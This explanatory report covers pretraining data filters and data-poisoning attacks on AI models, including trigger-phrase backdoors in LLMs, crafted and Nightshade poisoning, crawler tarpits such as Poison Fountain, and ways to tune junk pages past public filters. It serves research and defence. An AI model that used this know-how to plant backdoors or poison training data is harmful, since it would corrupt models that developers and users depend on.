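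To choose that share, the DCLM team trained models with 7 billion parameters on the top 10%, 15% and 20% of documents and tested them on 22 tasks. The models scored 41.0, 39.8 and 38.7 respectively, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score, so the team kept the top 10%. The choice of positive examples mattered more than the threshold. When the filter used Wikipedia articles as positive examples, the model trained on the top 10% scored only 35.7.

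The best threshold also changes with the size of the run. *Beam Model Technical Report* divides web text into 20 tiers by quality score. The top three tiers worked best in the smallest tests, and the top six worked best in the largest. The team expected the trend to continue, so it kept nine tiers, or 45% of the tokens. A threshold chosen in a small proxy run can therefore be too strict for the main run, which needs more text and is harmed more by repeating it.

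### How much filtering helps

The clearest evidence comes from comparisons in which only the filter changes. The DCLM team started with web text that had passed heuristic filters and deduplication, added one more filter at a time, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each result.

| Added filter | Score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Top 20% of pages by links from other sites | 26.1 |
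| Language model asked whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best filter added 2.7 points, while ranking by links made results worse. Filtering and deduplication together discarded more than 98% of the text, reducing a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion.

Later projects have improved on DCLM partly by discarding less at the heuristic stage. CuraWeb relaxed Gopher's limits and kept 87.3% of its documents, whereas the original limits would have kept 32.6%. A small neural network then scored each document's writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and filtering on those scores removed about a third of the documents. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, averaged 48.1% on ten tests when trained on CuraWeb and 46.3% when trained on DCLM. CuraWeb also differs in its deduplication and sampling, so the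 whole gain can't be attributed to the filters.

Beam's developers isolated the classifier's effect more carefully. They ranked the same English text with DCLM's classifier and with their own, then trained a series of models on each ranking. Models trained on DCLM's ranking would need 1.35 times as much compute to match those trained on Beam's. Using DCLM's classifier would therefore waste about 26% of the training compute, comparable to the loss from heavy repetition in the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues.

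### Form rather than truth

Much of a quality classifier's benefit comes from removing noise, rather than from finding text like its positive examples. Nait Saada and colleagues found that as they made the filter stricter, their models usually did better on test questions but often got worse at predicting the positive examples. This happens because the scoring formula gives a high score only to documents that are unlike ordinary web pages as well as like the positive examples.

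The same team tested whether the scores actually measure quality. If they did, a model trained on high-scoring text should do better even on low-scoring text, because clean examples are easier to learn from. This held for the team's own mixtures of clean and dirty documents, but not for text sorted by a classifier. The team concludes that the scores mostly reflect style and subject.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) show in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that changing only a document's style can get it past a quality filter. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and by about 0.4 with the other two. With the usual cut-off of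 3, between 5% and 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

Some of those changes are justified, since rewritten pages can be better training data than the originals. But the classifiers seem to score documents too high. Their training scores came from a large language model, and when people rated 100 of the documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

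The filters fail more plainly on false statements. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. The poisoning service's text also scored above DCLM's threshold far more often than real English pages did (42.6% against 11.2%), probably because it reads like technical documentation. Code filters have the same weakness. The StarCoder2 dataset's filters check syntax and structure, and they barely reduced the defective share of the service's code, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

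*CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes factual accuracy and causal reasoning in its quality scores. Several large language models rate sample documents from 0 to 1, where scores up to 0.4 are low quality and scores of 0.7 or above are high. A model with 0.3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a whole crawl, then learns to imitate these ratings. A model that small can store few facts, so its ratings probably depend on whether a text reads like accurate writing.

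Larger models struggle too. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested how well six language models could find errors in the poisoning service's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92. Developers can at least check code by running tests and confirming that the functions it calls exist.

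### When the attacker can test the filter

An attacker can test text against a public pipeline before publishing it, as often as they like and without anyone noticing. How much this helps depends on what they control. In Graf and colleagues' test, a commenter gained no significant benefit from it.

A site owner controls the whole page and has much more to gain. *Anti-AI in the Wild* built its own tarpit pages and changed one formatting detail at a time. One such change cut the share of pages that survived FineWeb's pipeline from 92% to 16%. An attacker could use trial and error to find a format that survives more often.

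Layered filters make this harder, provided they measure different things. If three filters each pass 20% of some kind of junk independently, only 0.8% gets through all three. If all three pass the same junk, the full 20% gets through. The tarpit experiment suggests that real pipelines differ in useful ways. DCLM's pipeline rejected every version of the pages except one, and it passed 4.4% of that version. FineWeb's pipeline passed only 0.3% of the same version.

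Keeping a threshold private protects less than keeping the classifier private, because an attacker can aim well above any likely cut-off. A private classifier helps particularly if it ranks documents differently from the public ones. Beam's developers tested several classifiers on about 100 documents that a stronger model had ranked. The correlation with that ranking was 0.02 for DCLM's classifier and 0.88 for their own, so text tuned to score well with DCLM's classifier would probably gain little in Beam's pipeline. However, publishing filters lets other researchers find their faults, as most of the studies here did.

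### Comments and source reputation

Filters that score whole pages can hardly detect planted comments, because the comments make up only about 6% of an average page. If the rest of the page would score 0.80 and the comment zero, the average weighted by length is still 0.75.

Comment-aware extraction solves this by separating comments from the main text before scoring, so the pipeline can delete them or filter them more strictly. It wouldn't need to recognise every website's layout, because WordPress runs most pages with comments. Filtering comments separately seems better than deleting them all, because the same deletion rule could also remove forum discussions, and popular forum answers are the kind of text that DCLM's classifier was trained to score highly.

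Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. That would penalise good articles for what strangers might write below them, so it makes more sense to penalise only the comments. Graf and colleagues did not test any of the defences they suggest.

Filtering by source reputation can help remove whole websites of junk, but reputation is a poor measure of quality. In the DCLM comparison, keeping only well-linked pages produced a worse model than adding no filter. Using trusted collections doesn't reliably help either. Replacing a third of the training data with material from Wikipedia, books, GitHub and similar sources improved a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points but worsened one trained on DCLM by 1.2 points.

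Reputation is more useful for deciding how much text a site may supply, although expired domains let an attacker buy it.

### What strict filters throw away

Rules written for ordinary prose work badly on technical text. In a line such as "x = 3 + 4", only one of the five items separated by spaces contains a letter, so a page full of such lines fails the 80% rule. Beam's developers applied the standard rules to the technical web pages in their finished dataset and found that the rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens about mathematics, code and science. That is 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the unique text in the training mix.

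*Anti-AI in the Wild* found an even larger loss. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of 2,000 pieces of real documentation from open-source software projects, while C4's kept 55.3%. The rule on letters was the main cause of removals from the poisoning service's text, but it removed real documentation at a higher rate, so tightening it to stop such a service would do more harm than good.

The usual remedy is to identify technical pages first and treat them differently. Beam sorts pages into mathematics, code, science and general text, then filters each group by its own rules. CuraWeb sends technical documents straight to the quality model. Junk that resembles code or equations can therefore bypass the heuristics, so the quality model has to catch it.

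Other languages need their own rules. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so a minimum word count is of little use. The Japanese team required at least 400 characters, at least 20% of them hiragana, the script used for grammatical words. They also rejected pages with more than 50% katakana, the script common in product names, because those pages were often spam. These and other rules kept about a quarter of the pages. A quick first check for Japanese, which used only a page's title and declared language, had already missed about 3.3% of the Japanese pages.

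Strict filtering can leave too little text in languages that have less data than English. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers trained models on 103 billion tokens in a single language. They had to repeat the Arabic text ten times when they kept only the top 10%, and five times when they kept the top 20%. In the other languages, each token appeared at most twice. A looser filter would avoid the repetition but let in more junk. An attacker also needs less junk to fill a given share of a smaller language's data.

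A language detector is likely to be less confident about a dialect than about the standard language, so a high confidence cut-off removes more dialect text. Classifiers can also narrow the range of subjects. In FineWeb-Edu, the three largest of 26 subject areas hold 48.2% of the documents, compared with 26.5% in CuraWeb.

### Turning filters against good text

An attacker could try to make a pipeline reject other people's pages rather than accept the attacker's own. The evidence for this risk is indirect. The closest demonstration is still the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, in which training on messages full of ordinary words made the filter give ordinary mail higher spam scores.

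An attacker could in principle mistrain a web classifier in the same way, because its negative examples are a sample of the web. A kind of page that is three times as common among the positive examples as on the web would score 0.75. If an attacker published enough imitations to double the number of such pages on the web, the ratio would drop to 1.5 and the score of the genuine pages to 0.6. That would take as many imitations as there are real pages of that kind, which is only practical for a rare kind. The attack would also work only if the developer retrained the classifier on the new crawl.

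When a filter keeps a fixed share of documents, junk that passes can also push good documents out. In an extreme case, where a pipeline keeps the top 10% of documents and the 2% that are junk all score above the cut-off, junk takes a fifth of the places. With the pass rates measured for DCLM's classifier, 42.6% for the poisoning service and 11.2% for real pages, 2% junk would become about 7% of what remains. If the developer instead sets a fixed score as the cut-off, based on an older crawl, junk still gets in but doesn't displace good documents.

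Blocklists based on statistics are probably the easiest to abuse. Under the Japanese team's rule, a forum with 10,000 pages would lose all of them if 11 named a dating site. Ordinary comment spam could cause that by accident, so a person should review any large or useful site before such a rule removes it.

In the only relevant measurement for single pages, comments planted by Graf and colleagues did not significantly lower a page's chance of passing Olmo 3's filters. That is fairly reassuring, but those comments were meant to pass the filters, and comments written to get a page rejected might do more damage. Separating comments from the main text would protect the article in either case.

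Developers can watch for all these problems by comparing the mix of subjects and websites before and after each filter. Li and colleagues did this for CuraWeb and found that the heuristic rules changed each major subject's share by less than one percentage point. If one subject suddenly shrinks, reviewing a sample of the rejected pages should show whether the filter is removing junk or good text.

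## Can a small number of planted documents degrade a whole model?

No published experiment shows that a few hundred documents can make a large language model worse in general. The widely repeated figure of 250 documents comes from models that wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaved normally without it. Crafted poison has ruined small image classifiers when it made up only 1% of the training data, but the attacker in that experiment could see the model's parameters throughout training.

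### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times.

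Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger.

To measure the damage, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute had the models continue ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. Without the trigger, text from the two largest models stayed below a perplexity of about 30, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

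The 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

### Why a rare trigger needs so little data

The likely reason is that the trigger never occurs in ordinary text. A larger model trains on far more clean documents, but none of them trains it to write anything else after the trigger. Poison meant to make a model worse at ordinary English lacks this advantage, because every clean document counteracts it. If the 420,000 tokens only took up space, they would waste less than two millionths of the largest model's compute.

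The clearest check on general ability comes from a related test in which Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Its scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a larger dose, 0.1% poison, also left general benchmark scores within one point of a clean model's, while the triggered behaviour survived further training on clean data.

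Press reports often blur this distinction. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* mentions the trigger but also says that so little data "can disrupt models regardless of their size". Campaigns that urge people to poison AI training data also cite the figure.

A trigger can still deny service in particular places. Anthropic gives an example in which someone could put the phrase on certain websites so that models become unusable when they retrieve those pages. A trigger can also spoil many kinds of work at once. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that poisoned examples of instructions and answers reduced accuracy by an average of 39.3 points across hundreds of tasks that the poison did not include. Five poisoned examples per training task did almost as much damage. An attacker who chose a common word as the trigger to make the harm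 general would lose the advantage that makes 250 documents enough, because clean text would contain the word too.

The researchers did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and their own post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, removed the backdoor. But those post-training tests used small models and simple methods, and Hu's backdoors did survive post-training, so it isn't a dependable defence.

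Studies of general damage use much more poison than backdoor studies do. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, uses larger shares of poisoned data because it measures overall degradation, comparing poisoned language models with clean ones on ordinary text.

### Poison crafted while the model trains

Random junk is an inefficient way to degrade a model because it isn't designed to harm that model. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested how much more damage an attacker could do with data that is. At every training step, their attacker calculates a harmful change to the model's parameters, searches for images that would move the parameters in that direction, and adds those images to the batch.

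The team attacked a small network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. When crafted images made up 1% of each batch, training diverged in three of four runs, leaving the network no more accurate than guessing. The attacker had to know the current parameters and the training algorithm, have a separate set of similar images, and insert new crafted images at every training step, but did not need to see the clean images in the batch.

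The choice of optimiser made a large difference. The network failed under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, whose rescaled updates limit sudden jumps. Adam's training did slow down:

| Poison in each batch | Passes over the data before accuracy peaked | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 67.1% |
| 1% | 5 to 6 | 66.3% to 66.4% |
| 10% | 10 to 19 | 63.6% to 65.7% |
| 20% | 17 to 34 | 61.2% to 62.5% |

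A developer facing the 20% attack would therefore pay for at least four times as much training and still get a worse model. But the 1% share that ruined the other network had little effect here. That is mildly reassuring for developers of language models, who mostly train with Adam.

Bouaziz and colleagues call their attack impractical for now. An attacker who publishes web pages has to write them before training starts, when the parameters they would target don't yet exist, and can't choose when the model will train on them. The experiment is closer to collaborative training, in which outside participants contribute at every step.

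### A threshold for poison prepared in advance

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who prepares all the poison beforehand. The attacker picks a bad set of parameters as a target and tries to make training end there. Training can settle at the target only if the clean and poisoned examples pull equally hard in opposite directions:

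(1 − λ) × g_clean + λ × g_poison = 0

Here λ is the share of poison in the combined data, and each g is an average gradient at the target. A bad model fits the clean data poorly, so g_clean is usually large, and the poison has to cancel it.

In a classifier with two classes, one example can pull only so hard. Let t be how confidently the target model gives a poisoned example its assigned label. The example's pull towards the target, measured along the target's own parameters, is

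t / (1 + e^t)

The pull is weak when t is small, and also when t is large, because then the model already fits the example and has little left to learn from it. It peaks at about 0.28, when t ≈ 1.28. If the clean examples pull away from the target with an average strength G, the attacker needs at least G / 0.28 poisoned examples for every clean one. That minimum is as much poison as clean data when G = 0.28, and 5% as much when G = 0.014.

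Methods that predict a number, such as linear regression, have no such threshold. An extreme enough example can shift the fitted model as far as the attacker likes, so any share of poisoned data above zero can be enough to degrade it.

Lu and colleagues chose targets for five image classifiers that lowered accuracy by 20 to 71 points. The formula put the thresholds at about 1 to 2.5 poisoned examples per clean one, or 50% to 71% of the combined data. These thresholds predicted the results well, but the limit they could prove for classifiers with more than two classes is 4 to 11 times lower, and it keeps falling as the number of classes grows. A language model chooses among tokens much as a classifier chooses among classes. With 50,256 tokens, the same formula gives a limit about 28 times lower than the two-class one, so the theory does little to rule out attacks on language models.

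A share below the threshold can still do harm, because the threshold applies to one particular target. With only 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, a standard image network fell from 95% accuracy to 81%. That attacker needed the clean training data and a target model of the same design. In another test, on handwritten digits, the drop in accuracy shrank from 9.6 points to 5.9 when the team limited the poison to the range of values found in real images.

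### Images altered to resist training

The other kind of availability attack, from computer vision, uses invisibly altered images called unlearnable examples. Suppose someone adds faint stripes to every photo of a cat and faint dots to every photo of a dog. A model trained on these photos can tell the two apart by the patterns, which are easier to learn than what a cat looks like. New photos have neither pattern, so the model does badly on them.

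*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) found that the patterns from existing methods were almost linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of pixel values is nearly enough to identify the class. Patterns that Yu built to have this property worked just as well, and took seconds instead of dozens of hours to make for a large dataset. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) later found that a linear classifier reached only 40% accuracy on one method's patterns, although a small neural network could separate them. It therefore seems that the patterns need only be simple, not linearly separable.

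The shortcut stops working if the model also trains on enough unaltered images, because only the real features help with those. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), adding altered images to clean ones changed accuracy only slightly compared with training on the clean ones alone. A developer whose dataset is half altered therefore gets about the same accuracy as from training on the clean half alone, which is why most methods alter every image.

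Altering every image of one class can be enough to stop a model from learning that class. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) altered only the bird photos in a dataset, and accuracy on birds fell to nearly zero while the other classes were largely unaffected. These methods can keep a model from using someone's own images, but they do little damage to what it learns from everyone else's.

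The protection is also fragile. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) shows that simple networks can detect the altered images by the same pattern that gives the model a shortcut. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) tested purpose-built defences, two of which raised accuracy above 80% against every protection method tried. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to ignore small changes to its input, is less reliable. Against the method in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), it brought accuracy to 74.5%, which is 21.5% below training on the original images.

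*TextCloak* (2026) applies the idea to text, to protect it from people who would fine-tune a language model on it. Fine-tuning sets are small, so one owner's documents could fill most of one, but no owner controls most of the text in a web crawl.

### Nightshade

Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a tool for artists, attacks models that generate images from text. It alters a picture of a dog so that a model processes it like a picture of a cat, although people still see a dog. About 100 such images were enough to make Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, draw cats when asked for dogs. The attacker needs an open image generator to prepare the images, but no access to the victim's model.

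Such a small number of images is enough because each concept makes up a small part of the training data. In a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. In a model trained from scratch, the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the number of clean images related to the concept.

Damaging the whole model took far more poisoned images. Shan and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion XL with 100,000 clean images and poisoned a growing number of concepts, using 100 poisoned images for each. The table shows image quality as FID, where lower is better. A generator that outputs pure noise scores 49.4.

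| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned images | Share of the update | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 47.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, even unrelated prompts such as "a person" produced visibly worse pictures. Similar damage to a model trained from scratch on a million images took about 500 poisoned concepts, with poisoned samples making up nearly 5% of the training data. This is good evidence that many small attacks can together degrade a whole model, although the poisoned samples were a substantial share of the training data in both cases.

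The filters that Shan and colleagues tried barely weakened Nightshade, but later tools work better. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a system that recognises and removes the alterations. It detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) removed the protection added by six schemes by giving ordinary image generators a simple text instruction.

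### The routes compared

| Route | Poison needed | What the attacker needs | Harm | Shown on large language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger phrase | 250 documents | No knowledge of the model | Only when the trigger appears | Yes, up to 13 billion parameters |
| Poison crafted at every step | 1% of each batch | Current parameters, training algorithm, similar data | General | No |
| Poison crafted in advance | 3% for moderate harm, about half or more for the worst targets | Clean training data and a target model | General | No |
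| Unlearnable examples | Nearly all of a class or dataset | Control of the data to protect | Limited to the altered data | For fine-tuning only |
| Nightshade, one concept | About 100 images | An open image generator | That concept and related ones | No |
| Nightshade, many concepts | 5% to 20% of the images | An open image generator | General | No |

### What robust training can guarantee

Ordinary training averages the gradients of many documents, and one extreme value can shift an average by any amount. If 99 numbers are close to 10 and one is a million, the mean is about 10,000, but the median is still about 10. Robust training replaces the average with something more like a median, or removes outliers first. In principle, this limits the damage from any kind of poison, as long as it makes up a small enough share of the data.

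Robust averaging can't reduce the damage to zero. Suppose up to 1% of the training data could be poison, and 1% of the data is in an obscure dialect. The text alone can't show whether the dialect pages are genuine, so a method that guards against every possible poison has to risk losing them. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a theorem that robust averaging has a minimum error, and that this minimum rises with the variety of the data and the size of the model. Web text is varied and language models are large, so the guarantee that robust averaging provides may be too weak to be useful.

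In experiments on small models, filtering out unusual gradients gave partial protection. Bouaziz and colleagues tested a rule that discards gradients far from the rest. The rule was set to tolerate 10% poison, but an attack with 5% poison, designed to stay close to the clean gradients, still did severe damage. Lu and colleagues tested Sever, which removes the examples with the most unusual gradients. With 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, Sever reduced the drop in a digit classifier's accuracy from 9.6 points to 5.6.

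Sever needs a gradient for every example. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix would take 44 exabytes. Compressed gradients would need less space, but Sever's guarantee might not hold for them.

Certified defences come with a proof that no change to fewer than a given number of training examples can alter a particular prediction. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer leads by more than 2B votes, B poisoned examples can't overturn it.

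This protection can lower accuracy more than the attack does. In one of Lu's tests, poison equal to 0.8% of the clean data lowered a digit classifier's accuracy by 2.25 points. Splitting the data into 1,200 parts reduced that loss to 1.29 points, but it also lowered accuracy on clean data from 98.0% to 94.7%, because each model had so little data to learn from.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates of robustness to poisoning from classification to generated text. It distinguishes proof that poisoning won't change an output at all from proof that poisoning won't change it into a particular harmful one. Neither proof directly guarantees a model's general quality.

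Voting would also be impractical against a large volume of junk. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 12 billion tokens if Olmo 3's training mix were split evenly among them. Withstanding poison in 0.1% of the web documents would take more than 6 million models, each trained on less than a million tokens, roughly the text of seven novels.

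## What have crawler traps and poisoning campaigns achieved?

Crawler traps have wasted a lot of crawling, and a little of their output has reached a public web archive and a released training set. Nobody has shown that this output made a language model worse. The traps and poisoning services now in use are the closest thing to a real availability attack on web training data, although many of their operators mainly want crawlers to leave their sites alone.

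### What the tools serve

| Tool | Released | What a crawler receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | January 2025 | Slow-loading pages of scrambled prose and links |
| Iocaine | January 2025 | Pages of titles, stray words and links |
| AI Labyrinth | March 2025 | True but irrelevant articles written by AI |
| Poison Fountain | December 2025 | Code and text with deliberate errors |

A pseudonymous programmer created Nepenthes and named it after a carnivorous pitcher plant, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. A site owner links to it from an ordinary page, and every page inside links to more. The text comes from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. In *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), one operator describes using Homer's *Iliad* as the sample.

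According to the documentation for iocaine 1.0.0, its developer modelled the tool on Nepenthes but relied on software in front of the website to send suspected AI crawlers to junk pages and everyone else to the real ones. Version 3.5.1 also puts marked addresses in the junk pages, so the site can recognise a scraper that later returns through a real browser and requests one of them.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, describes its AI Labyrinth tool in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). When a customer turns the tool on, Cloudflare adds hidden links that only suspected scrapers receive. The links lead to pages that an AI model wrote in advance, which cover scientific facts because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. Cloudflare reasons that no person would follow four such links in a row, so it adds any visitor that does to its list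 of known bots.

Poison Fountain's main purpose is to damage models. Website owners forward crawler requests to its developer's server, which generates new material for each request. One sample was a plausible news report about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist. Another was valid code with two branches swapped, so that it discards values it should save.

Few people seem to have adopted these tools. *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched 931,640 Reddit posts about AI and found 3,312 that discussed a concrete action against it, of which 151 concerned data poisoning. Of 45 discussions of Poison Fountain, 12 included a claim that someone had deployed it. The project's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its forum. By contrast, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

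### How much crawling the traps waste

The best measurement of wasted crawling comes from a website with a practically endless supply of pages, which Dan Silvers built for an invented company. Silvers reports in *Feeding the Crawlers* (2026) that the site served a billion requests in five months, for 969 million different addresses. Alibaba's crawler for its Qwen models made 248 million of those requests, OpenAI's GPTBot 151 million, Tencent's crawler 97 million and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million.

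Silvers welcomed the bots, so the experiment shows how easily they get stuck in an endless site, but not how often they ignore a ban. A billion requests is also small by industry standards. In March 2025, AI crawlers sent Cloudflare's network more than 50 billion requests a day, or a billion about every half hour.

Crawlers also seem to budget their visits poorly. Silvers divided part of the site among subdomains, and most of the largest ones each drew about 10 million requests, according to the site's traffic logs. Silvers suspects that many crawlers treat every subdomain as a separate website. A page budget for the whole domain, like IRLbot's, would prevent this.

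*Anti-AI in the Wild* also compared Iocaine with an ordinary site whose pages had the same size and number of links. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. The Iocaine crawl still had 5,053 addresses waiting when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. Each request had added more than four new addresses on average, so the crawl would have continued until it reached one of the crawler's own limits.

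Traps also strain their operators' resources. Qwen's crawler once overwhelmed Silvers's server, and the experiment relied on donated computing and bandwidth. Iocaine's developer designed it to use about as little power as serving a stored file, which reduces the site owner's burden relative to the crawler's. Nobody has published what the wasted requests cost an AI company.

### What reached public archives

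A company may fetch junk without keeping it. The data that commercial crawlers store is secret, so *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 instead. It looked for eight addresses that Reddit users had said were serving generated junk.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |
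| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

If those six crawls were each about the size of August's, together they held nearly 13 billion pages, and the 704 captures made up about one page in 18 million.

All three sources that Common Crawl captured belong to the people who built the tools. The list included one independent deployment of Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of it. The study therefore provides no evidence that ordinary website owners who installed these tools have gotten anything into the archive.

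The count is still a minimum, because the search began with sites that people disclosed on Reddit. The team also checked two sites that no post had mentioned, both run by Iocaine's developer, and found another 4,353 distinct documents. Even with those, the junk is roughly one page in 2.6 million.

FineWeb contains much less. Its crawls end in June 2025, so only one of the three sources, the Nepenthes maze, could appear in it. The researchers scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from the maze, the tarpit page described earlier. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and its timestamp matches Common Crawl's capture to the second. The scan would have missed pages from mazes the researchers didn't know about.

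### Which junk survives the filters

Reddit users asserted in 11 of the 43 discussions with testable claims that the junk would get past filters, and in 16 they expected filters to remove it. To test this, the researchers ran about 2,000 pages from each tarpit and 968 pieces of Poison Fountain text through reproductions of three public pipelines. The Nepenthes pages came from two versions, one with books as its sample text and the other with web pages. The last row of the table shows ordinary crawled pages that had passed the language detector.

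| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, from web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary English pages | 33.2% | 46.8% | not reported |

Poison Fountain's text got through C4's pipeline about as well as ordinary English pages, but did much worse in FineWeb's. Nepenthes's text usually failed because of FineWeb's own quality rules, C4's rules about lines, or DCLM's quality classifier.

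FineWeb's pipeline dropped 1,999 of 2,000 Iocaine pages at text extraction because the pages have no article body and the extractor found no main text. In DCLM's pipeline, the language detector removed 93.9% of the pages and the heuristic rules removed the rest. These filters mattered because DCLM's quality classifier scored 89.7% of the pages above its threshold when the researchers ran it alone.

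The blogger's tarpit was far more successful. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the tarpit's archived pages, and C4's kept 63.6%. For the formatting experiment described earlier, the researchers copied the tarpit's page format and filled the pages with Markov text based on nineteenth-century scientific prose. After a trivial formatting change, FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages instead of 16.4%, but Nepenthes and Iocaine might not gain as much from the same change.

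The filters failed most clearly on code. Three researchers read 164 code samples from Poison Fountain and found false facts, broken logic, misused functions or nonexistent functions in 66.5% of them. Yet StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6% of all the Poison Fountain code they had collected, compared with 95.0% of files from GitHub. The researchers didn't audit ordinary code, which also has bugs, so their results don't show how much worse the planted code is.

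StarCoder2's training code comes from software repositories, but Poison Fountain serves web pages. The 93.6% figure therefore applies only if someone uploads the code to a public repository, which at least one tool already automates.

Checking whether functions exist would not help much in detecting Poison Fountain's code. Among Python samples that used the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's referred to something the library doesn't contain, compared with 3.8% of real samples. Most of the planted errors are in how the code uses real functions, so developers would have to run tests to find them.

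### Has any model become worse?

No one has published a study of a model trained on output from Nepenthes, Iocaine, AI Labyrinth or Poison Fountain. Nightshade's makers, however, trained image generators on altered pictures and measured the damage.

Claims of harm to language models are nevertheless common. Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025) suggests that feeding crawlers nonsense could "hasten model collapse". The United Nations University lists the same possibility as a strength of tarpits. Neither provides measurements to support the claim. Tarpit text is also more like the random noise that Ru and colleagues tested than like the model output that causes model collapse.

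The quantities found so far are much too small to matter by volume. If all 564 archived documents were of average length and ended up in a training mix the size of *Olmo 3*'s, they would supply about 470,000 tokens, or 0.000008% of the mix. Ru and colleagues saw little harm even with 5% noise.

Private crawls could contain much more. If OpenAI had kept all 151 million pages that GPTBot requested from Silvers's site, and they were as long as average web documents, they would hold about 127 billion tokens, or 2% of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. But the site assembles its pages from prepared lists of text, so deduplication would probably remove many of them. Outsiders can't check how many OpenAI kept.

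Campaigners can't rely on the 250-document result either. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase in every poisoned document, which gave the model a consistent pattern to learn. Each error that the researchers confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in 2,000 responses, so a model is unlikely to learn any one of them. Training on the output might make a model write slightly worse code, but that would depend on the share of bad code in the training data.

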